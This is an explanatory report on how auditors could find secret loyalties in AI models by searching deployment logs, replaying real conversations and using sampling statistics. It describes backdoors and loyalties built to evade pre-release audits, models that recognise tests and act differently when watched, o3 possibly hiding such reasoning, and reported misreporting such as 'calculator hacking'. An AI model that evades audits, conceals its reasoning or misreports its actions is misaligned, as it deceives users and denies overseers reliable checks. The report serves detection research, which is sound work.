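# Auditing live AI usage logs for hidden loyalties that appear only in deployment

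## Hidden loyalties and the records of live use

An AI model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately given it a disposition to advance one particular actor's interests, without disclosing it. Most of the models in question are large language models, which power chatbots, coding assistants and the software agents that carry out tasks for businesses. People use them to compare suppliers, draft policy papers and write code, so even a slight bias in the answers could be worth a lot to the actor it favors.

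Researchers call that beneficiary the principal. A well-made loyalty changes the model's behavior only under an activation condition, a set of circumstances that may arise in real use but hardly ever in a laboratory, so tests before release may find nothing. The remaining evidence is the record of the model's behavior after release. Companies that run AI models store many of the conversations, and an auditor (a person or body that checks the model's behavior) can search them for signs that one actor repeatedly benefits.

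### What counts as a secret loyalty

The definition comes from Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. A model is secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, give a version that an auditor can measure. They treat a loyalty to a principal A as a shift in probabilities that appears only when the activation condition is present:

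P(output favors A | condition present, loyal model) > P(output favors A | condition present, baseline model)

The baseline is the same model without the loyalty, and the two models behave alike outside the condition. Lamerton and Roger also require that the loyalty was in place before deployment, that the model does not reveal it, and that it does harm when active. Because their inequality defines a loyalty as a difference between two rates, a single logged reply can rarely prove one. The auditor of a live product will also often have no clean baseline model to compare with.

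If a retailer announces that its shopping assistant recommends the retailer's own goods, customers can discount the advice. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with such overt loyalties. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the document commits the company never to use system messages, the instructions it adds to a conversation itself, to compromise objectivity on purpose in products such as ChatGPT. An auditor can check a model's conduct against a published aim like this, but has to infer an undisclosed aim from the conduct alone.

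In some intermediate cases, the business using the model knows about the loyalty but its customers don't. For example, a shop that builds its assistant on another company's model can give it a hidden instruction to promote the shop's own brand. An auditor can read that instruction in the full record, but a loyalty that came from training leaves no such instruction there.

Models also favor some actors by accident, for instance because their training text mentions a brand often and favorably. This is not a loyalty, because nobody chose it, but it can look like one from outside. Kwon and colleagues cite the case of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which consulted Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described this behavior as unintended. Accidental favoritism also differs from what Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call "systematic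 ideological bias", which is a slant that an attacker has deliberately trained into a model across all contexts. They consider it the least worrying kind of subversion because evaluators can uncover it by repeatedly prompting the model on sensitive topics.

A secret loyalty most closely resembles a backdoor. In a standard backdoor, the attacker chooses a trigger and a payload in advance, then trains the model to respond to the trigger with the payload. The trigger might be an odd string of characters, and the payload a particular flaw in the code the model writes. With a secret loyalty, according to the essay *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, the attacker supplies only a goal, and the model works out during use whether the situation is favorable and which action would help. This makes some established detection methods less effective. Neural Cleanse, for example,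 looks for the smallest input change that will push a classifier toward each possible label, and flags any label that needs a suspiciously small change. It relies on a shortcut from trigger to output, which a loyalty that responds to the meaning of a whole situation may not create.

The literature draws the line between backdoors and secret loyalties in different places. The online post of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* classifies secret loyalties as a specific kind of backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the attacker's method may be identical in both cases, and that the difference lies in what the model can do once it has the goal. They reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme for an attacker without any trigger, which they judged existing models could not yet do. Kwon and colleagues' broader use of "secret loyalty" suits log audits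 better, because an auditor who finds favoritism in the records cannot tell at first how much strategy lies behind it.

### Two dimensions

Kwon and colleagues place loyalties on a plane with two axes. Activation breadth runs, in the wording of Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to "continuous, model-assessed context". Action-space breadth runs from one pre-specified action to whatever the model selects by its own judgment. The corners might look like this:

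| | One preset action | Actions the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | A code word in a file makes a coding assistant insert one particular security hole. | A code word from the principal's agent makes the model help that agent by whatever means suit the task. |
| **Broad activation** | In any conversation where praise would help the principal's firm, the model adds the same favorable sentence. | In every task the model looks for an opening to help the principal and picks the means: a softened criticism in one report, a rival's bid misread in another. |

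A commenter on *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* gave an example of a code word with open-ended consequences. Someone tells a model that it is secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party, and that an unexpected mention of bluebells is its handler's signal to act. The commenter argued that the model would need no further teaching because it already knows who the party is and what it wants. The essay's author conceded the point about knowledge, but thought that getting a model to pursue the goal reliably through poisoned training data alone should still be harder than linking a trigger to an output. Both said that experiments would have to settle how much harder.

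What an auditor can search for in the logs depends on the action axis. A preset sentence or flaw recurs, so a plain text search may catch it. When the model picks its own means, only the beneficiary stays the same from one record to the next, so the auditor has to start from a finite list of candidate beneficiaries. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts roughly 25 high-priority principals among senior officials of hostile, US and allied governments and the leaders of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if every insider with access to training infrastructure is included. Those figures cover people who might use a loyal AI to gather power. They leave out ordinary companies with something to sell, which would make the list much longer.

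### Who is who

The developer is the organization that trained the model. The deployer runs it for users and holds the logs. One company is often both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A bank that runs someone else's model on its own machines is only a deployer. The user types the request or hands over the task. The auditor may work inside the deployer or come from outside.

Two of these terms have other meanings in related texts. The *Model Spec* uses "developer" for a customer who builds an application on OpenAI's programming interface (API). "Principal" is even easier to misread. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), which covers AI agents that interact with strangers on a user's behalf, the principal is the user. Lawfare describes Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude as a hierarchy of "principals" in which Anthropic keeps ultimate authority. In work on secret loyalties, the principal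 is the hidden beneficiary, never the user who gives the instructions.

When the attacker is an outsider, the deployer is an obvious partner for an audit. Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the likeliest attackers, and a company whose model was corrupted by a foreign service has good reason to open its records to someone who can help. But the principal may also be one of the company's own leaders. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence internal reviews. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* ranks company leadership alongside state actors among its top concerns for much the same reasons, since executives and technical leads have direct access to the training infrastructure and can get around monitoring requirements. Where the developer is also the deployer, the person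 who put the loyalty in may therefore have a say over the logs that would expose it. A deployer can also be a milder kind of ally, such as a business partner of the principal that would rather not know about the loyalty.

### An invented example

The following example is invented, and the rest of the discussion uses the same numbers. An AI assistant handles 10 million conversations a day. Someone has trained it to favor the principal's firm, which sells to other businesses. The activation condition is that a real purchasing officer is choosing a supplier, and 1 conversation in 100,000 meets it. In 70% of those conversations, the assistant acts on this loyalty and steers the officer toward that firm.

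- 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 conversations a day that meet the condition
- 100 × 0.70 = 70 conversations a day in which the loyalty fires
- 70 ÷ 10,000,000 = 7 per million

The other 30 officers get an ordinary answer. The 70% has some basis, since Lamerton and Roger measured activation rates of about that size in models they had trained for the purpose. The other figures are round numbers that aren't based on measurements. On the two axes, the example falls between the corners. The aim of the action is preset but the wording varies, and the condition is a type of situation that the model has to recognize from context, so there is no code word to look for.

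The example uses a commercial motive for simplicity, but that may not be the most likely motive. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated groups off their list of main attackers because they consider the technical effort too great for the payoff. That reasoning applies more to an outside criminal than to an insider who already controls a training run. The arithmetic would be the same if the officer worked for a defense ministry.

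### What one record contains

A log is the stored record of production traffic, the real conversations and agent tasks that a deployed model handles. In OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a conversation is a list of messages. Each message has content and a role, which identifies its source as OpenAI, the API customer, the user, the model or a tool. It may also have a recipient, such as the web browser the model is calling, and settings, such as a cap on the length of the reply. A log useful for an audit also records the time and the exact version of the model. For one of the 70 officers, the record might hold a request to compare four makers of industrial pumps, two web searches by the model with their results, and a reply that ranks the principal's firm first.

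The stored exchange might not show that the person asking is a purchasing officer. OpenAI states that in API use, the model cannot determine whether there is an end user apart from the customer, or how its messages relate to what that user does or sees. The stored exchange lacks this information too, unless the customer adds it. The activation condition in the example depends on who is asking and why, so an auditor must often guess from the text whether a conversation met it.

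Logs also commonly lack the model's reasoning. Some of OpenAI's models write a hidden chain of thought before they answer, which OpenAI does not show to users or API customers, except potentially in summary. API customers may also be unaware of system messages that OpenAI has inserted. How much an auditor can see therefore depends on whose copy of the log they have. With only the customer's copy, the auditor could not rule out that an instruction from the model's maker, rather than a trained loyalty, led the model to put the pump company at the top.

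A full transcript can still mislead an auditor. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software shortens it before the model processes it, so the stored text may contain passages that had no influence on the reply. API customers can also submit messages under the model's role that the model didn't write, and an auditor could wrongly attribute these to the model.

Last, the record ends with the AI's reply. Separate purchasing files show whether the officer bought the pumps, at what price, and whether a rival's were better. A log can show steering, but showing harm usually requires other evidence.

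### Blocking a reply and auditing the record

Banerjee and Aarne describe four ways to protect a model's integrity: securing the infrastructure, checking the training data, examining the model itself, and "AI control". AI control is based on the premise that certainty may be out of reach, and uses real-time monitoring to try to detect and block malicious behavior during deployment. Log auditing also examines behavior in live use, but does so afterwards, at a pace like that of examining the model itself.

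By the time anyone reads the record, the officer has already had the advice. A filter that screens replies as the model produces them could act sooner, but it must judge one conversation on the spot, and each false alarm denies a user a legitimate answer. In the example, it would have no good reason to block a polite comparison of pump makers with a defensible winner. An auditor can compare that reply with thousands of others, search the same records again with a new definition of what to look for, or check whether the favored firm wins as often when the person asking is a student writing an essay. Blocking works best against acts that are plainly harmful on their own, such as putting a security hole in a piece of code. Steering of the kind in the example shows up only as a pattern across conversations, so finding it requires stored records.

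## Why tests before release can miss a loyalty

Before release, developers test a model by sending it prompts and reading the replies. If some of those prompts read convincingly like a purchasing officer's request to compare pump makers, the assistant in the example would show its loyalty about seven times in ten. But the auditor may not know to test this situation. The model may also detect the test and not show the loyalty. And some loyalties depend on conditions that a laboratory can't supply, such as next year's date or a customer's real order history.

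### The auditor does not know the condition

Lamerton and Roger tried standard audits on models whose loyalty they already knew. The models were versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available language model, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The principal was a politician they call A. When a user expressed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help A, the models encouraged the user, even toward violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

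In 200 test conversations that met this condition, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the condition, and in at most 1 of 100 conversations where a different politician stood to gain. An auditor who happened to try the right kind of conversation would therefore have had a good chance of seeing the loyalty.

The auditors had black-box access, so they could send text to the model and read its replies but couldn't look inside it. Five of their techniques were static, with prompts written in advance. In one, the auditor asked the model outright whom it served. In two others, the auditor wrote the start of a confession and the model finished it, either in its reply or in a pretend private notebook. The last two dropped the chat format and had the model either continue a text about its loyalty or write both sides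 of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 replies per model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. The table gives the best result for any technique and size, and the range across the three sizes when all five techniques are pooled.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Best single result | Five techniques pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
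| 3 | As level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 17% | 3–6% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | 33% | 5–17% |

Zero detections in 30 replies is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 11%. Pooling the five techniques gives zero out of 150, which lowers the upper limit to about 2%.

The zero at level 3 is the most surprising, since those auditors knew when the loyalty would be triggered. Part of the explanation is that auditors using these techniques mostly ask the model about its loyalty and do little to simulate the situation that would trigger it. The scoring was also strict, as a confession counted only if it named the politician, the condition and the behavior. The zeros therefore show that these models don't confess, but not that it would be impossible to observe the behavior directly.

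A second kind of audit came closer to testing that. It used Petri, a language model agent that invents scenarios and holds whole conversations with the model under test. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits per model at each level. At levels 1 to 3, the loyal models scored about the same as unmodified ones, and a manual check confirmed that the loyalty had never been triggered. Even when the agent knew the condition, it still had to guess which politician to bring up.

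At level 5, when the agent knew both halves, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of the audits. But the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its audits, apparently because small models often go along with extreme prompts. To separate loyalty from general compliance, Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in A's place. With the static techniques, the rate was 18% for A and 4% to 8% for the others. An auditor with a good guess can therefore confirm it, but only by comparing the results with those for similar actors.

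They suggest that an auditor could test every pairing of a plausible condition with a plausible principal, though they consider a brute-force version too expensive. With the 25 or so high-priority principals counted earlier, 100 candidate conditions and 20 audits per pairing, the total is 50,000 audit conversations, which a large developer could probably afford. With 2,000 principals, it rises to 4 million. Arguably, the bigger problem is that the condition that triggers the loyalty may not be among the 100 tested.

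These results come from small models and a single kind of loyalty, so they could understate or overstate how easily tests would catch other loyalties. The loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the prepared ones. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could make it equally reliable in both, but a more reliable loyalty would also be easier for an auditor to see if they set up the right scenario. However, a judge (a language model that labels conversations against a written definition) can spot encouragement of political violence far more easily than a slanted supplier ranking.

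The experiments also left out white-box audits, in which the auditor inspects the model's internal numbers and activity. In their ICML abstract, Lamerton and Roger conclude that such audits and monitoring of training data are probably needed alongside black-box tests. They tried monitoring by having a language model rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. Five of the seven conversations with the top rating were plants when one conversation in eight was planted, and one of three was a plant when the share was about 3%. Even one hit would give an honest developer a reason to investigate. The check is less useful to an outside auditor who lacks the training data, or when the attacker decides which data the auditor sees.

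### Triggers that nobody can guess

An auditor might eventually have guessed the condition in those experiments. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can choose a trigger that no feasible amount of guessing will find.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly sells applicants instructions for changing a few details of their applications, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model always approves them. The bank tests the model on sample applications and finds nothing wrong, because a random sample will almost never contain an altered one.

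The construction uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message comes from its supposed sender. The sender uses a secret key to turn a message into a matching string of characters, called the signature. Anyone with the corresponding public key can check the match, but nobody can feasibly produce a matching signature without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature checker to the loan model. The checker treats one part of each application as the message and another part as the signature. If they match, the checker sets the decision; otherwise, the original model does. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the original and altered models treat differently.

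The proof assumes that testers have realistic computing power and that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography also assumes they exist. A tester who examines the model's internals might notice the checker, which the basic design does not hide, but still could not construct an input that triggers it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that an attacker can plant while running the agreed training method on the agreed data, by tampering only with the random numbers the method starts from. Even someone with the complete network and its training data cannot efficiently tell the result from an honestly trained model, as long as certain mathematical problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. The researchers present this version as a proof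 of concept, and it covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, whose random part stays fixed during training.

Both constructions are for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, so neither result automatically carries over to a chatbot. But *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites later work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic checks directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models.

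The signature construction works only if someone with the secret key prepares the input. It fits a loyalty with a code word, where the principal's agent contacts the model and identifies itself, but not the pump example, where the purchasing officer has no key and writes in plain English. A loyalty meant to act on ordinary customers needs a condition that they meet, and a tester could in principle meet it too. The result therefore rules out black-box testing for loyalties with a secret signal, but such testing might still work for others.

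Logs have a clear advantage for auditing loyalties triggered by a secret signal. The signal has to reach the model to work, so a complete log contains it. In the bank's case, the files contain both the altered application and its approval. An auditor who suspects that approval can resubmit the application with one digit changed. In the basic construction, the change breaks the signature and the model returns to its original decision. Goldwasser and colleagues note, however, that a more careful attacker could make the trigger survive small changes. The auditor still needs a reason to suspect that particular approval among perhaps millions that look the same.

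An auditor who has both the log and the model's weights, and who finds the signature checker inside the model, can run it over the whole log to identify the entries that triggered it. This works because checking a signature takes only the public key, which is part of the checker. The search was not possible before release because there were no triggered entries to find.

Seeing old triggers may not help anyone predict new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call their signature backdoor non-replicable, because even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't produce another. Kaneko shows that this protection disappears when the attacker works only by poisoning, which means adding examples to the training data whose labels follow the secret rule. If a training procedure can teach the rule to a model from a set of labeled examples, a defender with an equally large set can run the same procedure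 and learn the rule too. According to Kaneko, the defender's only remaining difficulty is getting enough representative examples of the trigger, and in live use those examples collect in the log.

Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. Kaneko hid a rule that depended on one secret position in a sequence of numbers. After 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With 1,000 examples, the defender's models reached 67% to 79%. When the rule used a cryptographically hard key, both sides did no better than a coin toss.

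The pump assistant steers 70 officers a day, so collecting 1,000 examples would take about two weeks and collecting 10,000 almost five months, assuming someone can already identify them. In Kaneko's experiments, triggered outputs were easy to recognize because the backdoored model always gave the same fixed reply. There is no such marker when a model with a hidden loyalty words its advice differently each time. The proof also doesn't cover an insider who edits the weights directly.

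Kaneko also tested what a defender can do before there is any traffic. Piccolo, a tool that searches a model's internals for likely trigger words, supplied good enough examples for rules that required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but most attempts failed at ten. However, the search started from the exact reply the backdoor would produce, which an auditor looking for an unknown loyalty wouldn't have.

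### The model recognizes the test

An auditor may stage the right situation and still see nothing, because the loyalty may appear only when there is evidence that the situation is real. The loyalty Lamerton and Roger studied had this condition. Their level 3 instructions for Petri listed three conditions, the last of which was evidence that the scenario was real, with no researcher probing the model and nobody asking abstract philosophical questions.

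A model could apply such a clause more easily if it can recognize that it is probably being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured this ability in GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. They gave transcripts to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The giveaways were often simple, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or looking for help with schoolwork.

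In the pump assistant's case, these rates would favor the attacker. If the loyalty were inactive whenever the conversation looked like a test, the assistant would miss about 4 of its 70 daily chances. Out of 1,000 staged supplier comparisons, it would classify at most 11 as real and steer the officer in at most 8 of those. An auditor who read all 1,000 replies might attribute so few favorable rankings to chance.

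That calculation probably overstates the attacker's advantage, because it is easier for a model to tell a test from real use when it is asked and has the whole transcript to read than to notice unprompted in the middle of a task. Williams and colleagues also counted how often GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of such tests, and in 0.018% of production conversations. These figures are much lower, but the gap between tests and real use is still very large.

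Evaluation awareness can grow without anyone aiming for it. OpenAI found that the share of alignment-test samples in which its o3 model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over a stretch of capabilities training. That training included no alignment tests. OpenAI considers this awareness a form of "metagaming", its term for reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor a task. In a sample of ChatGPT production traffic, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns.

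Such counts depend on the model writing down its reasoning, which it may not always do. In one test that gave o3 a motive to falsify log entries, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in capability training to 2.7% in the released version, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI said it couldn't yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for the right reasons or had learned not to put these thoughts into words. A developer who finds no mention of a test in the reasoning therefore can't safely conclude that the model believed the situation was real.

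Logs avoid most of this problem, since most production conversations are real and look real. But OpenAI warns that if a model is used in a setting with strict limits on storing data, it may infer that a record of its behavior probably won't be kept. A model could act on its loyalty only when it reaches that conclusion, and an audit of the conversations the deployer kept would then find little.

### The condition exists only in the world

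Some conditions are hard or impossible to stage because the facts behind them don't exist yet or exist only in live systems. Suppose the pump assistant favored the principal's firm only after a particular public tender had opened. A tester could put a future date in the prompt, but the assistant also searches the web, and it wouldn't find the tender announcement before release. Or suppose the assistant favored the firm only when serving accounts with two years of genuine orders. A tester could invent the orders, but they would have to match every supplier catalog and shipping record the assistant can look up.

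The difficulty grows with the number of tools. Williams and colleagues write that a typical agent task can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on or change files, websites or services outside the conversation. Rebuilding all of these as they stood on a given day may be impossible in practice. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would be more realistic, but the model could then do the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

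One compromise is to have a second language model make up the tools' responses. In a test of this approach, the simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

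This is a strong result for the setting tested, about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own employees, chosen because OpenAI had the full state of the code. It is weaker evidence about an agent that buys things, because most of the answers that agent receives come from other companies' computers. The judge also looked for anything that seemed off, while a loyal model might act on a single fact, such as whether a certain tender is open. A simulator with only past information would get that fact wrong.

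### Replaying real conversations before release

It would be tempting to conclude that no test before release can work. Deployment simulation, the main method in Williams and colleagues' paper, is good evidence against so sweeping a claim. It is a form of replay, in which a model answers logged conversations again. The basic idea is to give the new model situations that real users created for the old one, which takes five steps:

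1. OpenAI draws a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit reads the new replies and looks for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. For every known kind of misbehavior, a language model with fixed instructions labels the replies. The resulting rate is the forecast for the new model.
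5. After release, the same labeling runs on the new model's real traffic, and OpenAI compares the outcome with the forecast.

The replayed conversations contain few signs of a test because real people wrote the prompts. The replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three of the paper's measures of evaluation awareness.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Its best-known result comes from 13 comparisons, pooled over three releases, in which the real rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and a baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). With so few comparisons, a few different outcomes would have changed these percentages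 noticeably. When smaller changes were included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 comparisons and the baseline in 16.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the fairest test because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes, though after the model's release. On average, they were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption works well when rates change little. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

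The largest miss involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the simulated and real working environments, which they think engineers can largely fix. Still, when they later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, the audit detected the behavior even though no one had described it beforehand.

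Outside auditors have no access to OpenAI's recent conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Five OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. For the three models in the main comparison, the predicted rates of misbehavior were on average within about a factor of three of the real ones, which is impressive given that the prompts were two to three years old.

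The method was much weaker on agent tasks. Six of the tracked categories involve tools or longer tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned, and for these the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat is of little use here because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages. Judging the replies without the model's private reasoning, as outsiders normally must, raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though predictions about concealed uncertainty worsened much more.

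### Which loyalties a replay would catch

None of the 20 categories in OpenAI's study measures favoritism, such as steering a buyer toward one supplier. They cover forbidden content, such as hate and help with violent crime, and misconduct toward the user, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The open-ended audit in step 3 might catch favoritism, but it is a search for replies that seem wrong on their own.

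The rarity of the condition is a further obstacle. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehavior once it turned up 10 times in the sample. In the 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, steering at the example's rate of 7 per million would turn up about 5 times. (How large a sample an auditor needs is a calculation of its own.)

A targeted replay would have a much better chance. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations in which a failure is likely, then correcting for this in the estimate. An auditor who searched a month of old traffic for people choosing a supplier could find up to 3,000 suitable conversations. If the candidate model answered all 3,000, it would steer the user about 2,100 times. Real officers wrote the messages, so the text contains whatever signs of real use the condition requires. The auditor doesn't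 have to guess the exact condition, only that purchasing is an area where a loyalty would be useful.

Replay also gives auditors a baseline, which they often lack for a live product, because the log already contains the old model's reply to each conversation. If the new model recommends one firm far more often than the old one did in the same conversations, the auditor should find out why. The cause could be innocent, such as newer training data, and swapping the firms' names in the prompt could help test this. The comparison would miss a loyalty that the old model shared. To look for such a loyalty, an outsider could give the same WildChat prompts to models from several developers and check whether one model stands out. Sheahan and Carroll gave such prompts to 15 models to compare misbehavior in general.

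Replay before release should therefore detect loyalties reasonably well if they appear in familiar situations, are visible in a single reply and don't depend on live tools. The pump example meets these conditions, but the replayed traffic would have to include the people concerned. OpenAI's sample excluded business accounts, among others, and a purchasing officer may well use one.

Replaying old conversations with a new model would work poorly against a loyalty that takes effect gradually. The replay keeps the old model's earlier replies and lets the new model write only the last one, so a loyal model can't influence the conversation over several turns. Williams and colleagues saw no clear benefit from simulating more turns in early experiments, but they were measuring other kinds of misbehavior. A loyalty could also depend on an event that hasn't happened yet, or on a use that customers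 haven't yet invented.

Replaying old conversations can't reveal a loyalty triggered by a secret signal. If the principal's agent will identify itself to the new model with a code word or a digital signature, the agent has no reason to use that signal with the old model, so replaying more of the old model's conversations wouldn't help. The signal will first appear in the log of the conversation in which the agent uses it.

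## How many conversations an audit must cover

How many conversations an auditor needs to read depends on how rare the behavior is and how often the judge makes mistakes. The pump assistant's log grows by 10 million conversations a day, and 70 of those show the loyalty. An auditor who read 10,000 random conversations from one day would have about a 7% chance of finding at least one that shows it.

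### The chance of seeing one case

Suppose the loyalty shows in a share p of all conversations, and the auditor draws n conversations at random.

- The chance that a given conversation doesn't show it is 1 − p.
- The chance that none of the n conversations shows it is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small.
- For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the chance of seeing none must be 5%, so e^(−np) = 0.05.
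- Solving for n gives n = ln(20)/p, or roughly 3/p.

The assistant steers 7 conversations per million, so an auditor with a perfect judge needs about 428,000 conversations. If the judge detects only 80% of the steered conversations, the detectable rate falls to 5.6 per million and the sample grows to about 535,000, or about 5% of one day's traffic.

It is also far more than developers' usual safety tests contain. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the same formula to eight widely used test suites. A 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once requires 2,995 prompts if its rate is 0.1% and 299,572 if its rate is 0.001%, but the largest suite had 2,100. Even the 100,000 public conversations that Sheahan and Carroll replayed are enough only for rates of about 0.003% or more, roughly four times the pump assistant's rate.

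A single case may also go unnoticed if nobody is looking for that kind of behavior. Williams and colleagues used a standard of 10 occurrences, which gave them a detectable threshold of about 0.003%. Under the same 10-occurrence standard, the auditor of the pump assistant would need about 2.9 million conversations.

### What a clean sample proves

Doctors have long faced the same problem with rare complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is 3/n. This is the earlier formula solved for p.

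If a sample of 428,000 conversations contains no steering, the rate is at most about 7 per million, with 95% confidence. At 10 million conversations a day, up to 70 officers a day could still be steered. If a loyalty steered 7 officers a day, a sample of this size would contain none of the steered conversations 74% of the time. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) makes the general point that a run of negatives can support a claim that a rate is below a chosen tolerance, but not that it is zero.

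If an auditor started with even odds between a loyalty that shows in 7 conversations per million and no loyalty at all, 428,000 clean conversations would move the odds to 20 to 1 against the loyalty. By Kaur's formula, it takes twice as many clean conversations to shift the odds by the same factor between that loyalty and one that shows half as often.

The rule of three also works within subgroups, and drug-safety specialists use it this way for patients of a particular age or sex. About 1% of the assistant's traffic concerns purchasing, so a random sample of 428,000 conversations contains only about 4,280 of them. If those are all clean, the rate among purchasing conversations could still be as high as 0.07%.

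### False alarms outnumber real cases

The calculation so far assumes that the judge misses some cases but never flags an innocent conversation. Suppose it also wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations, which would be good performance for a judgment as subtle as whether a supplier ranking is slanted. The 535,000 conversations would then produce about 535 false flags and 3 true ones. A flagged conversation would have roughly a 1 in 180 chance of being a real case, so a single flag would be a reason to look closer but would prove very little.

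The cause is the base rate, meaning how common the behavior is. *The First Positive* (2022) works through a test for something with a prevalence of 1 in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, every positive result is real. If it gives one false positive per 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are real. Missing true cases matters much less. If the test detects 90% of them instead of 100%, the figure falls only from 4.9% to 4.5%.

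An auditor might hope to subtract the expected false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction for this:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The judge in the example flags about 1,006 conversations per million. Subtracting 1,000 false alarms and dividing by 0.799 recovers the true rate of 7 per million. But if the real false-alarm rate were 0.11% and the auditor believed it was 0.10%, the same formula would give 132 per million, almost 19 times the true rate.

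To avoid such errors, people have to label a set of conversations by hand and compare their labels with the judge's. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where the judge marked 30% of the answers as correct, about 200 labeled answers were enough for a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide. The pump auditor needs far more because the signal is only 5.6 per million. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with a typical error of that size would take about 32 million hand-labeled innocent conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the labeled set is small.

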